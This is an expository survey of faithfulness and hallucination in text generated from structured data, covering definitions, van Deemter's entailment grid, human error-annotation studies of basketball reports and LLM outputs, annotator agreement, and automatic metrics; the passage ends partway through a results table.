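# Faithfulness and Hallucination in Text Generated from Structured Data and Dialogue States

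## How data become sentences, and what it means for a sentence to be faithful

Data-to-text generation turns structured input, such as a table, a database record or a list of facts, into prose. Data-to-text programs write weather forecasts, match reports and summaries of patient data, and dialogue systems use the same technique to word their replies. A generated text is faithful when everything in it follows from the input, and any content that does not is a hallucination. Neural networks write far more fluently than earlier rule-based programs, but they also hallucinate more. Hallucination is unusually easy to study when the input is structured, because a checker can compare each statement in the text with an explicit list of facts.

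Programs turned data into text before neural networks were used for the task. When a minor earthquake struck near Beverly Hills on 17 March 2014, the *Los Angeles Times* reported it within three minutes. As Gatt and Krahmer recount in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), a program had filled the gaps in a prepared text with the quake's recorded time, place and strength.

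### From three facts to a sentence

In an example from *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024), a database holds three facts about x: its type is restaurant, its food is Italian and its price is low. A suitable output is "x is an affordable Italian restaurant". Researchers call such an input a meaning representation, which is a small set of attribute-value pairs that the output sentence must express. Each attribute, such as food or price, is a slot. One can also write the same facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (x, food, Italian).

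A generator must choose what to say and how to say it. In the restaurant example, the first choice is trivial because there are only three facts and the text should include all of them. The generator must still choose which fact comes first, whether to write one sentence or three, and whether to describe a low-priced place as "affordable", "cheap" or "good value".

With richer data, choosing what to report becomes the hard part. Gatt and Krahmer describe a heart-rate monitor in a neonatal ward that produces a continuous signal, though a doctor wants only the few moments that matter. The program has to find the brief drops in heart rate, put them in order, decide that three of them belong in one sentence, and word the result as "there were three successive bradycardias down to 69". Older systems ran these steps in sequence, in separate modules. Neural systems mostly do everything at once,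 so nobody can inspect the list of chosen facts before the wording starts.

### How a generator picks its words

In a template system, a person writes the wording in advance and the program only fills the gaps. A football template might read "$player scored for $team in the $minute minute". For the restaurant, a rule would map the value "low" to the word "affordable" and insert it into a fixed sentence. Templates give their writers full control over the output, but they take a lot of manual work and produce repetitive prose. The output is usually faithful, unless the writer included a claim that the data don't support. For example, in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) built a template system for basketball reports whose last sentence always named the Dallas Mavericks and the Bulls as the next opponents, whatever the data.

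A sequence-to-sequence network learns its wording from examples. Its makers collect thousands of inputs, each with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote about that input (or about the same event). One half of the network, the encoder, turns the input into lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, produces the text one word at a time: at every step it computes, for each word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next, given the input and the words so far. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, write the score of a whole text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an input $x$ as

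$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the words of the references score as high as possible. After "x is an affordable", the restaurant input ought to push nearly all the probability onto "Italian". But if many of the training texts mention children or a river view, those words keep some probability as well, whatever the input contains. The formula rewards likely words, and it has no separate term for supported ones.

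A program can turn these probabilities into text by taking the likeliest word each time, drawing a word at random in proportion to its probability, or extending a handful of promising partial texts in parallel (beam search). Li and colleagues attribute much unfaithful output to the random draw, which occasionally picks an improbable word. But beam search can also produce unfaithful text. One report from a network that Wiseman and colleagues ran with beam search placed a game in Salt Lake City and a few sentences later had the visiting Houston Rockets winning "in front of their home crowd", presumably because the phrase is common in basketball writing.

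Large language models, the third family, need no restaurant examples. The user writes the data out as text, with some markup to keep the structure, and adds an instruction such as "describe this restaurant in one sentence". The model generates words one at a time by the same formula, with the prompt in place of $x$, but its probabilities now come from training on an enormous body of general text. It has therefore learned a great deal about what Italian restaurants are usually like, none of which is in the three facts. Li and colleagues, writing in 2022 about models of the GPT-3 generation, judged that this kind of pretraining had made texts fluent, informative and fairly controllable but had not solved the faithfulness problem.

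### Five datasets

Most of the research on faithfulness in this field relies on a handful of public datasets.

- E2E: Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, paired 5,751 restaurant meaning representations, of three to eight slots each, with about 50,000 descriptions by crowd workers.
- WebNLG: Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *The WebNLG Challenge*, set the task of putting triples into words, and the data card GEM's *web_nlg* lists one to seven triples per input and some 45,000 English texts.
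- RotoWire: Wiseman and colleagues matched the statistics of about 4,900 basketball games, on average 628 records per game, with professional summaries of around 337 words.
- WikiBio: Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, took more than 700,000 fact tables about people from Wikipedia, together with the biographical sentences that go with them.
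- ToTTo: Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, built over 120,000 training examples, each of them a Wikipedia table with a few highlighted cells and a one-sentence description of those cells.

The datasets differ in how much they let the generator choose which data to express, and this affects what counts as an error. In WebNLG, the text should express every triple. In RotoWire and WikiBio, the generator chooses what to include. E2E falls in between, because Novikova and colleagues let their writers skip a value that seemed unimportant. In ToTTo, an annotator has already highlighted the cells to describe, three of the 87 in the median table.

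### Faithful is not the same as true

Suppose the data for a basketball game record that the Memphis Grizzlies were the home team, but not where the game was played. A generated report that places the game in Memphis is very likely correct. However, the location does not follow from the data, because the league occasionally stages "home" games abroad. The report is therefore unfaithful on this point even if the game did take place in Memphis.

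The example is from *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, where Thomson and Reiter (2020) use it to argue for the opposite policy. They have annotators mark only what is untrue in the world. If a system with no information about upcoming fixtures says that the Phoenix Suns will next play away in Boston, they call it pure hallucination but count no error if the Suns do play there. They chose this policy mainly because readers care about truth, but also because an annotator who knows basketball can look up what happened without worrying about which tables a particular system had received.

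This seems right for a reader, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to know how a generator behaves, because a lucky guess about Boston is no evidence that the next report will be right. A faithful sentence can also be false, as when a restaurant is described as affordable because the database lists last year's prices. For this reason, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. It also cites earlier work that treats the source itself as "the facts", in which case the two words mean the same thing.

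Definitions differ on what it means for a sentence to follow from the data. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (2024) defines hallucination as a set difference, $H = T_C \setminus T$, where $T$ is the set of triples in the input and $T_C$ is the set of triples that the text expresses. Given the single triple (Ted, lives in, New York), a sentence that says Ted lives in New York and gives the city's population as 8.4 million expresses an extra triple, which counts as a hallucination even if the figure is correct. This definition is easy to compute, but read strictly it is too harsh. If a table gives one team 103 points and the other 95, "won by eight" follows from the table even though no record states it. Parikh and colleagues' annotators used a more generous rule, under which a table supports a phrase if the phrase appears in the cells or titles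 or can be logically inferred from them.

Hallucinations are either contradictions or unsupported additions. A contradiction, which much of the literature calls an intrinsic hallucination, is a statement that the input rules out. An unsupported addition, or extrinsic hallucination, is one that the input neither supports nor rules out. In Ji and colleagues' examples, the input describes the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced. A sentence that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the input, and one that puts it in San Diego makes an unsupported addition. Similarly, if a basketball table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for Houston, "(18-4)" contradicts it, and a claim that the team has won six of its last seven games is an unsupported addition. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a recent survey, still uses this division and notes that an unsupported statement may be accurate.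 Such statements can be welcome as background in summaries of news articles, but Ji and colleagues observe that tolerance for them is very low in data-to-text work.

An omission occurs when the text leaves out input content that it had to express. This is a different fault from hallucination, and an entirely faithful text can still be useless if it omits the one fact that mattered.

People also make unsupported additions. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reproduces an E2E pair whose input describes a pub called The Cambridge Blue, with English food and cheap prices. The human writer described it as serving "delicious Tuscan Beef for the cheap price of £10.50". A reference text that adds to its input or leaves things out is called a divergent reference, and a network that trains on this one receives the beef and the exact price as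 part of the correct answer.

Outside this field, the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, trace the change from unfaithfulness to a source, to falsehood about the world, to the narrower idea of an error that a model states with confidence. They favour the last definition, but they audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined the term that way. On their definition, the population of New York would not be a hallucination, because it is correct. The older sense survives in data-to-text work because there is always a source to compare the text with.

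### Van Deemter's grid

Researchers classify errors differently even when they can check the output against its source, and van Deemter uses the restaurant example to show how much they differ. In response, he proposes sorting every possible output by logic alone. If $I$ is the input and $O$ is the output, $I \models O$ means that $O$ is true whenever $I$ is true. The classification depends on whether $I \models O$ and whether $O \models I$.

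The text matches the data if both conditions hold. "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" meets both if we accept "affordable" as a way of saying that the price is low.

If the output follows from the input but the input does not follow from the output, the only error is omission. For example, if the input gives a restaurant's cuisine and price, "x is an Italian restaurant" is accurate but leaves out the price.

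If the output entails the input but the input does not entail the output, the output adds information that the input does not support. For example, "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" conveys all three facts in the input plus a fourth that is not there.

That leaves the outputs where neither follows from the other, and here van Deemter adds a further test: does the input imply that the output is false ($I \models \neg O$)? If it does not, the two are independent. "x is a veggie restaurant" loses the food and the price and adds something new, which may or may not be so. If the input does imply that the output is false, they contradict each other, as with "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant". (This verdict needs a premise that the paper leaves unspoken, namely that a restaurant has only one cuisine. Allow two, and the Norwegian sentence becomes merely independent.)

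The extra test is needed only in this last group. If an output were both too strong and in conflict with the input, then $O \models I$ and $I \models \neg O$, hence $O \models \neg O$, and the output would contradict itself. Self-contradictory outputs do occur; van Deemter's example is "a veggie steak restaurant". He treats them as a separate kind of output that is too strong, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. Tautologies such as "x is Italian or not" follow from any input, so they count as too weak.

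The same scheme applies to numbers. If the input puts the temperature above 22 degrees, then "above 21" is too weak, "above 23" is too strong, "below 25" is independent, and "below 22" contradicts the input.

### One sentence, three verdicts

The grid combines two earlier proposals. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) says that a text contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from it. In the paper's example, the input says that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area". The output leaves out that Blue Spice is a pub and adds that children are allowed, so it fails both tests. Ji and colleagues, as above, separate contradictions from unsupported additions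 and do not cover omission. Thomson and Reiter sort errors by the part of the text that is wrong: a number, a named entity, another word, a misleading context, or a statement that nobody can check. Van Deemter applies the three schemes to the restaurant sentences as follows, with "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" replaced by plainer terms.

| Output | van Deemter | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
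|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | too weak | omission | not covered | not covered |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | too strong | hallucination | unsupported addition | incorrect word, or not checkable |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | independent | hallucination and omission | unsupported addition | incorrect word |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | contradiction | hallucination and omission | contradiction | not covered, or incorrect named entity |

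The second column of verdicts has the same entry for the vegetarian and the Norwegian restaurant, although the first sentence might be true and the other must be false if the data are right. The third column has the same verdict for an output that adds a detail and one that adds a detail and omits two facts. These differences matter in practice. For example, a diner on a budget learns about the price from the second sentence but not from the third.

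The entries in the last column are less certain than they look. Thomson and Reiter mark what is untrue in the world, so "veggie" is an incorrect word only if the restaurant serves meat, and neither the input nor the output shows whether it does. The same applies to the temperatures, all four of which van Deemter expects them to call number errors. But "above 21" is true whenever "above 22" is, so by Thomson and Reiter's own rule an annotator should accept it. Better labels would not remove this disagreement, because it is about what counts as an error.

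### Where the grid gives out

Vague words are the most common problem. Whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees depends on where someone decides warm begins, which would presumably differ between Oslo and Madrid. Generators have to use such words all the time because readers do not want a list of figures. Dušek and Kasner found this problem in E2E texts, where their entailment model (a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another) rejected "cheap" for a price under £20 and "adult-only" for a place that is not family-friendly. Most people would probably accept "cheap" but hesitate over "adult-only". Even the model answer for the restaurant depends on agreeing that "low" means "affordable".

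Some inferences are likely but not certain, such as that the Grizzlies' home game took place in Memphis. A statement that holds 99 times in 100 still fails the logical test, just like one that holds by chance. Van Deemter encountered this problem in a pilot study in which experts applied the grid to commercial advertisements. They found additions that could be inferred from the input with high probability, and he leaves open whether these are hallucinations. He also reports telling the annotators to overlook phrases like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because nobody could easily prove them false in court. That may be sensible for advertising, but, as he acknowledges, it replaces the original test with one about truth and liability.

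A sentence can also mislead without containing anything false. Thomson and Reiter list the example of a report that names the Grizzlies' leading scorer and continues "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Only the sentence's position suggests that he played for the Grizzlies, so a check of each statement in isolation would miss the error. Philosophers of language call this kind of suggestion an implicature. Omissions can create implicatures too. People who hear a weather forecast with no mention of a hurricane will conclude that none is coming. Figures of speech cause the reverse problem. "Wall-to-wall sunshine" is a fair description of a sunny day, but a checker that takes it literally will reject it. Van Deemter argues that "follows from" has to cover what a reader would take the sentence to mean. This is surely correct, but it makes the relation much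 harder to compute.

The grid also does not measure how large an error is or how relevant a sentence is to the input. "The cat is on the mat" is in the same cell as "x is a veggie restaurant" because both are independent of the input. An error in a patient summary that could change the treatment counts the same as a harmless one. If a 300-word game report is classified as a single unit, one wrong rebound count makes the whole report a contradiction, so it makes more sense to classify documents statement by statement.

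The most fundamental restriction is that half of the grid, which tests whether the input follows from the output, makes sense only when the text is meant to express everything in the input. This is true of WebNLG but not of RotoWire, where a summary that covered all 628 records would be very bad, so every good one will come out as too weak. In such cases Dušek and Kasner suggest checking only for hallucinations, unless the choice of facts is explicit. If it is, as with the highlighted cells in ToTTo, one can run both tests against the chosen facts. E2E is less clear-cut because its writers could skip what seemed unimportant to them, so whether a missing value is an omission depends on who is judging.

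All of this holds whether a template, a small network or a large language model wrote the text. The full grid applies when a language model has to put a set of triples into words. When the same model answers an open question or writes an essay, it has no input in the required sense, and, as van Deemter notes, only the cells for empty truths and self-contradictions still apply.

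## What people find when they check generated texts against the data

The simplest way to learn how often generated texts are wrong is to have people compare them with the data. Wiseman and colleagues asked readers to count the supported and contradicted facts in basketball reports. Thomson and Reiter's annotators highlight every wrong word or phrase and assign it to a category. Their method is slow, but it produces a list of errors that other people can check. Attentive readers will also notice mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

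### Basketball reports

Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, describe the protocol in full and apply it to 90 reports of about 300 words each. Three neural networks, published in 2017, 2019 and 2020, generated 30 reports each. One report covers a game that the Memphis Grizzlies won in Phoenix in November 2014, and four of its sentences contain ten errors in total.

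| Wording in the report | Category | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| The Grizzlies' record is 5-2 | number | they had no losses |
| "Monday" | name | Wednesday |
| "Talking Stick Resort Arena" | name | US Airways Center |
| The Grizzlies had a "strong" first half | word | they played it badly |
| They "out-scored" the Suns in that half | word | the Suns scored more |
| 59 points for the Grizzlies in that half | number | 46 |
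| 42 points for the Suns in that half | number | 52 |
| Marc Gasol was "leading" the team with 18 points | word | Mike Conley scored 24 |
| Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points | context | Thomas played for the Suns |
| Thomas's scoring average for the season | not checkable | no source gives it in this form |

The network got the winner, the final score and both players' points right. Much of what it got wrong was commentary on the numbers, such as who led and who played well. It also called the Suns' building the Talking Stick Resort Arena, a name the building was given only after this game, so the network presumably picked it up from reports of later games.

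The annotators were three crowd workers with American bachelor's degrees who first passed a test on a text that the researchers had already marked. They used four pages of instructions and a website of basketball statistics, and they did not have to look more than five games back. A curator then compared their marks and kept the errors that at least two of them had found. Annotators also checked 40 human-written reports from the same dataset in nearly the same way. The table gives the average number of errors per report.

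| Category | 2017 network | 2019 network | 2020 network | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 6.50 | 5.67 | 5.53 | 0.25 |
| Number | 10.33 | 7.50 | 4.67 | 0.93 |
| Word | 6.30 | 4.37 | 4.63 | 0.28 |
| Context | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| Not checkable | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 3.25 |
| Other | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 24.33 | 18.80 | 16.83 | 4.83 |

Number errors fell by more than half in three years, which accounts for most of the improvement. Name errors hardly changed, and by 2020 they were the largest category.

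The human writers made mistakes too, which surprised the researchers. Some were slips, such as writing 43 minutes of play where the table has 34. Others were matters of opinion, as when one writer called the Indiana Pacers "desperate" and the annotators objected that the team had won half its games. But most of the statements marked as errors in the human texts were ones the annotators couldn't check. Many of these may well be true, because the writers knew the history of the teams and had first-hand information. Thomson and colleagues found that when a network makes such a statement, it is almost always false. Excluding uncheckable statements, the human writers made about 1.6 errors per report and the networks made 16 to 23.

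Several checks support these counts. Thomson and colleagues planted 355 artificial errors in the human-written reports to keep the annotators alert, and 94% of them were caught by at least two annotators. In the networks' reports, each annotator found between 82% and 87% of the errors on the final list, and any two together found more than 95%. Four people then re-examined the 796 errors on which the annotators had not agreed exactly, and unanimously upheld 88% of them. Three of the four had done the original marking, so this check was not fully independent.

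The exact totals are less reliable, because a badly garbled sentence has no definite number of errors. One report mentioned a "Dwyane Dragic" of the Toronto Raptors. No such player exists, and his statistics partly matched both Goran Dragić, who played for Miami, and Lou Williams, who played for Toronto. One annotator assumed the sentence was about Dragić and marked seven errors, while another assumed it was about Williams and marked nine. Annotators were told to choose the reading with the fewest errors, but finding it requires trying every candidate. Similarly, the false claim about the Grizzlies' first half counted as four errors, although a reader would probably see one mistake. With only thirty reports per network, the gap between 18.80 and 16.83 may not mean much. The gap between any of the networks and a human writer is much too large for these uncertainties to affect the comparison.

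### Fresh data for large language models

Large language models made this kind of audit harder, because they learn from so much of the web that they may already have seen a public test set, including its reference texts. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by writing a program, QUINTD, that downloads new data from public websites and services. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they collected 100 test inputs for each of five tasks: weather forecasts, descriptions of mobile phones, ice hockey reports, captions for charts of health data, and descriptions of people, companies, countries and films from the database Wikidata. None of the inputs had a reference text, so the annotators could compare the output only with the data.

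Kasner and Dušek tested three open models with seven billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All four received the same prompt, which told them to use only facts they could derive from the data. A hundred crowd workers marked twenty texts each, 2,000 in all.

The instructions to the workers explain the four categories with a made-up phone description. The data list a Nokia 3310 in black, blue and grey with a display of 320 by 240 pixels. A display of "320x320" is incorrect. "Produced in Finland" is not checkable because the data do not include a country. "Available in black color" is misleading because it suggests the phone comes in no other colours. The fourth category, "other", is for text that is clumsy, repetitive or irrelevant.

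The basketball annotators labeled a claim "not checkable" if they could not find out in reasonable time whether it was true. QUINTD's annotators had to use the label whenever the data did not show whether a claim was true, even if they thought it probably was. In QUINTD, therefore, "not checkable" means an unsupported addition and "incorrect" means a contradiction.

| Model | Errors per text | Texts with any error | Texts with an incorrect fact | Texts with an uncheckable fact |
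|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.18 | 85.6% | 53.2% | 57.4% |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 49.6% |
| Zephyr | 2.58 | 75.6% | 46.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.39 | 60.6% | 38.0% | 28.8% |

Kasner and Dušek report that more than 80% of the open models' texts contain a semantic error. That is the average for the three models, and it includes texts whose only fault was in the "other" category, such as poor style. About half of the texts contradict the data. This is still far too high for practical use, as Kasner and Dušek concluded, especially since some of the contradictions concern the main point of the text. For example, when the ice hockey team Kristall Saratov lost a game, Llama 2 reported that it had won at home "with a final score of 1-5" and had led from start to finish.

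The kind of error depended on the input. The Wikidata inputs were short lists of facts. The models rarely got these wrong (0.11 incorrect facts per text) but added about one unsupported fact per text. The weather forecasts, which condensed five days of measurements, were the longest texts and had the most errors.

These three or so errors per text aren't directly comparable with the 17 to 24 in the basketball reports, because QUINTD's texts were only about a third as long. At the same density, 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the open models would contain between eight and eleven errors, and 300 from GPT-3.5 about five. Errors were still less dense than in the basketball reports, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw counts, and describing a phone is easier than writing a basketball report.

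### Counting what is missing

An annotator who highlights errors in a text cannot highlight a missing fact. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, solved this by having annotators mark the input as well. They used WebNLG, where any missing fact counts as an omission. Of the fifteen systems they tested, three rule-based programs and ten trained neural networks came from a 2020 competition. The other two were large language models without any training on the task, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Fifteen annotators each marked thirty texts, two from every system, so an unusually strict annotator would affect all the systems alike. The table shows errors per input triple.

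| Type of system | Omissions | Additions | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based programs | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
| Trained neural networks | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| Large language models | 0.195 | 0.305 | 0.005 |

The language models added the most and almost never repeated themselves. GPT-3.5 made twice as many additions (26) as omissions (13) in its thirty texts. Taken together, all types of system left out about twice as much when the input's subject area was absent from the competition's training data.

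The figures for the rule-based programs look suspiciously high, since such programs normally express exactly what is in the triples. The marking rules explain at least part of this, because annotators had to mark some errors that would not bother any reader. If a text turned the property "youthclub" into "youth team", or dropped the "AC" from "AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen", they had to mark both an omission and an addition. If a whole triple was missing, they marked its subject, predicate and object as three separate omissions.

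Systems with many omissions also tended to have many additions (a correlation of 0.72). The rule that counts one wrong word as both an omission and an addition would produce a correlation like this by itself. Huidrom and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that neural systems may overcompensate for content they have failed to express. The ranking of individual systems is also uncertain, because only one person marked each text and thirty texts per system is a small sample. The difference between the best neural network, with 25 errors, and the best rule-based program, with 27, is too small to be meaningful.

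### How far annotators agree

Annotators agree much better on how bad a set of texts is than on which words are wrong. In Kasner and Dušek's QUINTD study, two people marked errors in the same 100 texts. The correlation between their marks was only 0.36 for individual words, 0.53 for the number of errors per text, and 0.85 for the averages across each of the five tasks. Such an audit can therefore give a fair picture of a model overall even when many individual marks are doubtful.

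Many of the errors that people mark in generated texts are doubtful. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers who had passed a qualification test to mark errors in 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. When the researchers checked 108 of the workers' marks, they judged 49 to be fully correct and 4 partly correct. Another 17 had the wrong category, 31 were mistaken, and the researchers could not decide about the other 7.

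This result is startling because between 92% and 98% of each annotator's marks held up in the basketball study. The sample may explain part of the difference. Kasner and colleagues checked equal numbers of language-model marks from every category, and if they did the same for the human marks, the difficult categories would be overrepresented. But time probably matters more. The crowd workers spent about two minutes on each text, as did QUINTD's, which is not long to check a forecast against five days of temperatures, wind speeds and rainfall. The basketball protocol costs $30 per report for three annotators at roughly $20 an hour, which implies close to half an hour per person for a text about three times as long. The basketball annotators also knew the sport.

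So the percentages from the QUINTD study are less reliable than they look. Hurried annotators inflate the error rate by flagging things that are not errors and lower it by missing real ones, and nobody has shown that these effects cancel out. Careful marking is the obvious remedy, but at $30 a text it would have cost $60,000 for the 2,000 texts in QUINTD, or perhaps a third of that given their length. The quicker crowd marking costs about 50 cents a text.

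Agreement also depends on the kind of error. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) used QUINTD's inputs and its four error categories. Three researchers who worked on the project marked the same 240 texts. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

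| Category | Same words marked | Same number of errors per text | Same average per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | -0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| All errors | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

For "misleading", agreement is no better than chance at any level, even among experts on the same team, so counts of misleading statements are nearly worthless as measurements, although individual examples can still be convincing. Song and colleagues also describe "not checkable" as subjective, but their figures support this only in the last column. On single words and single texts, the annotators agreed about uncheckable facts roughly as well as about incorrect ones. The last column compares averages for only four systems on each task, so the drop to 0.50 may not be stable.

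"Misleading" is so difficult to judge because an annotator has to guess what another reader will conclude from a phrase like "available in black", whereas a display size can be checked against the data. Vocabulary can also cause disputes. The basketball annotators disagreed about a sentence on the Milwaukee Bucks' "frontcourt" because some people use the word for three positions and others for two. The researchers added a glossary, but it didn't always help, because annotators who think they know a word have no reason to look it up.

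Experts may also accept text that the annotation rules count as an error. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, trained a neural network on 3,033 Spanish-language weather reports from Galicia, used a program to find mismatches between its texts and the data, and asked a meteorologist how serious the hallucinations were. One text forecast showers with hail when the data mentioned only showers. The meteorologist rated this as acceptable, because rain across the whole region brings a chance of hail in some places. The hail would still count as an error under QUINTD's instructions. Both judgments are reasonable, but only QUINTD's is about faithfulness to the data. Because a program selected the cases, the study shows how an expert judges hallucinations but not how common they are.

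### Newer models, longer inputs and other languages

Error rates have continued to fall. QUINTD's crowd workers found about three errors per text from the seven-billion-parameter models, while Song and colleagues' annotators found between 0.4 and 1.3 per text from the best 32-billion-parameter model on each task. The comparison is rough because the annotators were different and Song and colleagues chose inputs that had led to errors of every category. An ordinary sample might well contain fewer errors.

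The best clue to which errors remain comes from LLM judges (language models prompted to find errors) rather than from human annotators. On QUINTD's test inputs, GPT-4 counted 1.76 incorrect and 0.38 uncheckable facts per text from GPT-3.5. In Song and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 counted 0.14 incorrect and 0.47 uncheckable facts per text from the newer GPT-4.1. Judges have different standards, so small differences between these counts aren't meaningful. But a twelvefold drop in incorrect facts, with no drop in uncheckable additions, is hard to explain by the change of judge alone. It also fits what human annotators found on WebNLG, where additions were the language models' main weakness.

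WebNLG's inputs have at most seven triples. *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences* (Osuji, Mille and colleagues, 2025) tests models on inputs of 8 to 69 triples about cities and people, with texts generated in English and Irish. Here too, LLMs did the judging instead of people, with two of them scoring the texts for 21 of these inputs. The largest models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B) scored well, and their scores fell only moderately as the inputs grew. They scored lower on avoiding additions than on avoiding omissions. Avoiding additions was also the only criterion on which a human writer and a rule-based program both matched or beat these models in both languages. The models' English texts averaged 262 to 315 words, against 191 for the human ones, which leaves more room for additions.

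In Irish, the large models scored slightly lower than in English, and GPT-4.1 did particularly badly on additions. Human evidence from other languages is thin. Thomson, who does not know German, used translation software to mark errors in a German basketball report generated by a neural network, and a native speaker confirmed the marks. The errors were of the same types as in English, but two minor problems with marking numbers were new. The score "103:82" was a single unit in the text, so Thomson could not mark only the wrong half. "Zweitbeste" (second-best) is a single word that contains a number, so a wrong ranking could be a number error or a word error.

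The judges in the long-input study also rated the large models' texts above the human writer's for grammar and fluency, particularly in English. Osuji and colleagues suspect bias, since the judges were themselves large models and one of them scored its own texts. They want people to assess both the texts and the judges' scores before anyone draws firm conclusions.

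## Measuring accuracy by word overlap, extracted facts and slots

Careful human marking is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a generator, so researchers use programs to score texts automatically. Some compare the wording with a reference text. Others extract facts from the text and check them against the data, or search the text for each slot's value.

### Comparing words with a reference

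BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is higher the more of an output's wording also occurs in a human-written reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is a smaller number. Papers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set and multiply it by 100. ROUGE, a similar measure from text summarisation, gives more weight to how much of the reference the output covers.

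The formula does not use the input data. Suppose the reference is "x is an affordable Italian restaurant". The false sentence "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" shares five of its six words with the reference, and three of its five two-word sequences. "x serves cheap Italian food" is faithful, but it shares only two of its five words and no two-word sequence. Having several references helps a little, since one may say "cheap". But a wrong cuisine or score still changes only a word or two, and stock phrases count as matches whether or not they are true of the game being described.

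### Extracting facts and looking them up

Wiseman and colleagues found BLEU unsatisfactory for long documents and designed a four-step check on content for RotoWire. They reasoned that extracting facts from a finished report is much easier than writing an accurate one.

1. A program finds every player, team and city from the database that the report mentions, and every number, whether in digits or in words. It skips misleading numbers such as the "three" in "three-point".
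2. It pairs each name with each number in the same sentence. "The Atlanta Hawks defeated the Miami Heat, 103-95" yields (Miami Heat, 95) and (Miami Heat, 103), among other pairs.
3. A classifier decides which of 39 types of record a pair expresses, if any. It should label (Miami Heat, 95) as points and reject (Miami Heat, 103).
4. The program looks for the resulting record, (Miami Heat, points, 95), in the table for that game.

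The classifier combines six small neural networks, which learned from the human-written RotoWire reports and their tables. When a name and a number in a report matched a record, the type of that record served as the label. Sometimes more than one record matches, for example when a player has five assists and five rebounds. The training objective therefore accepts any matching type:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{e,m} \log \sum_{t \in t(e,m)} p(t \mid e, m; \theta)$$

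Here $e$ is a name, $m$ is a number, and $t(e,m)$ is the set of record types that fit the pair. On reports outside its training data, the classifier was over 90% accurate and recovered about 60% of the relations that the records supported.

Wiseman and colleagues derive three scores from the extracted records. Let $G$ be the set of records extracted from the generated text, $R$ the set extracted from the reference, and $S$ the set of all records in the table. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) expresses the first two as ratios of set sizes.

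$$\text{relation generation precision} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}$$

$$\text{content selection precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{content selection recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}$$

The third score, content ordering, compares the sequence of records in the two texts. It depends on how many insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps would turn one sequence into the other, and a higher score means a closer match.

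Only relation generation measures faithfulness. Content selection measures agreement with one journalist's choice of facts, so a correct statistic that the journalist left out lowers precision. The table shows the scores of Wiseman and colleagues' template system and of their best network, which could copy values from the input data. All figures except the number of records are on a scale from 0 to 100.

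| | Template | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Relation generation precision | 99.3 | 71.8 |
| Records extracted per report | 49.6 | 12.8 |
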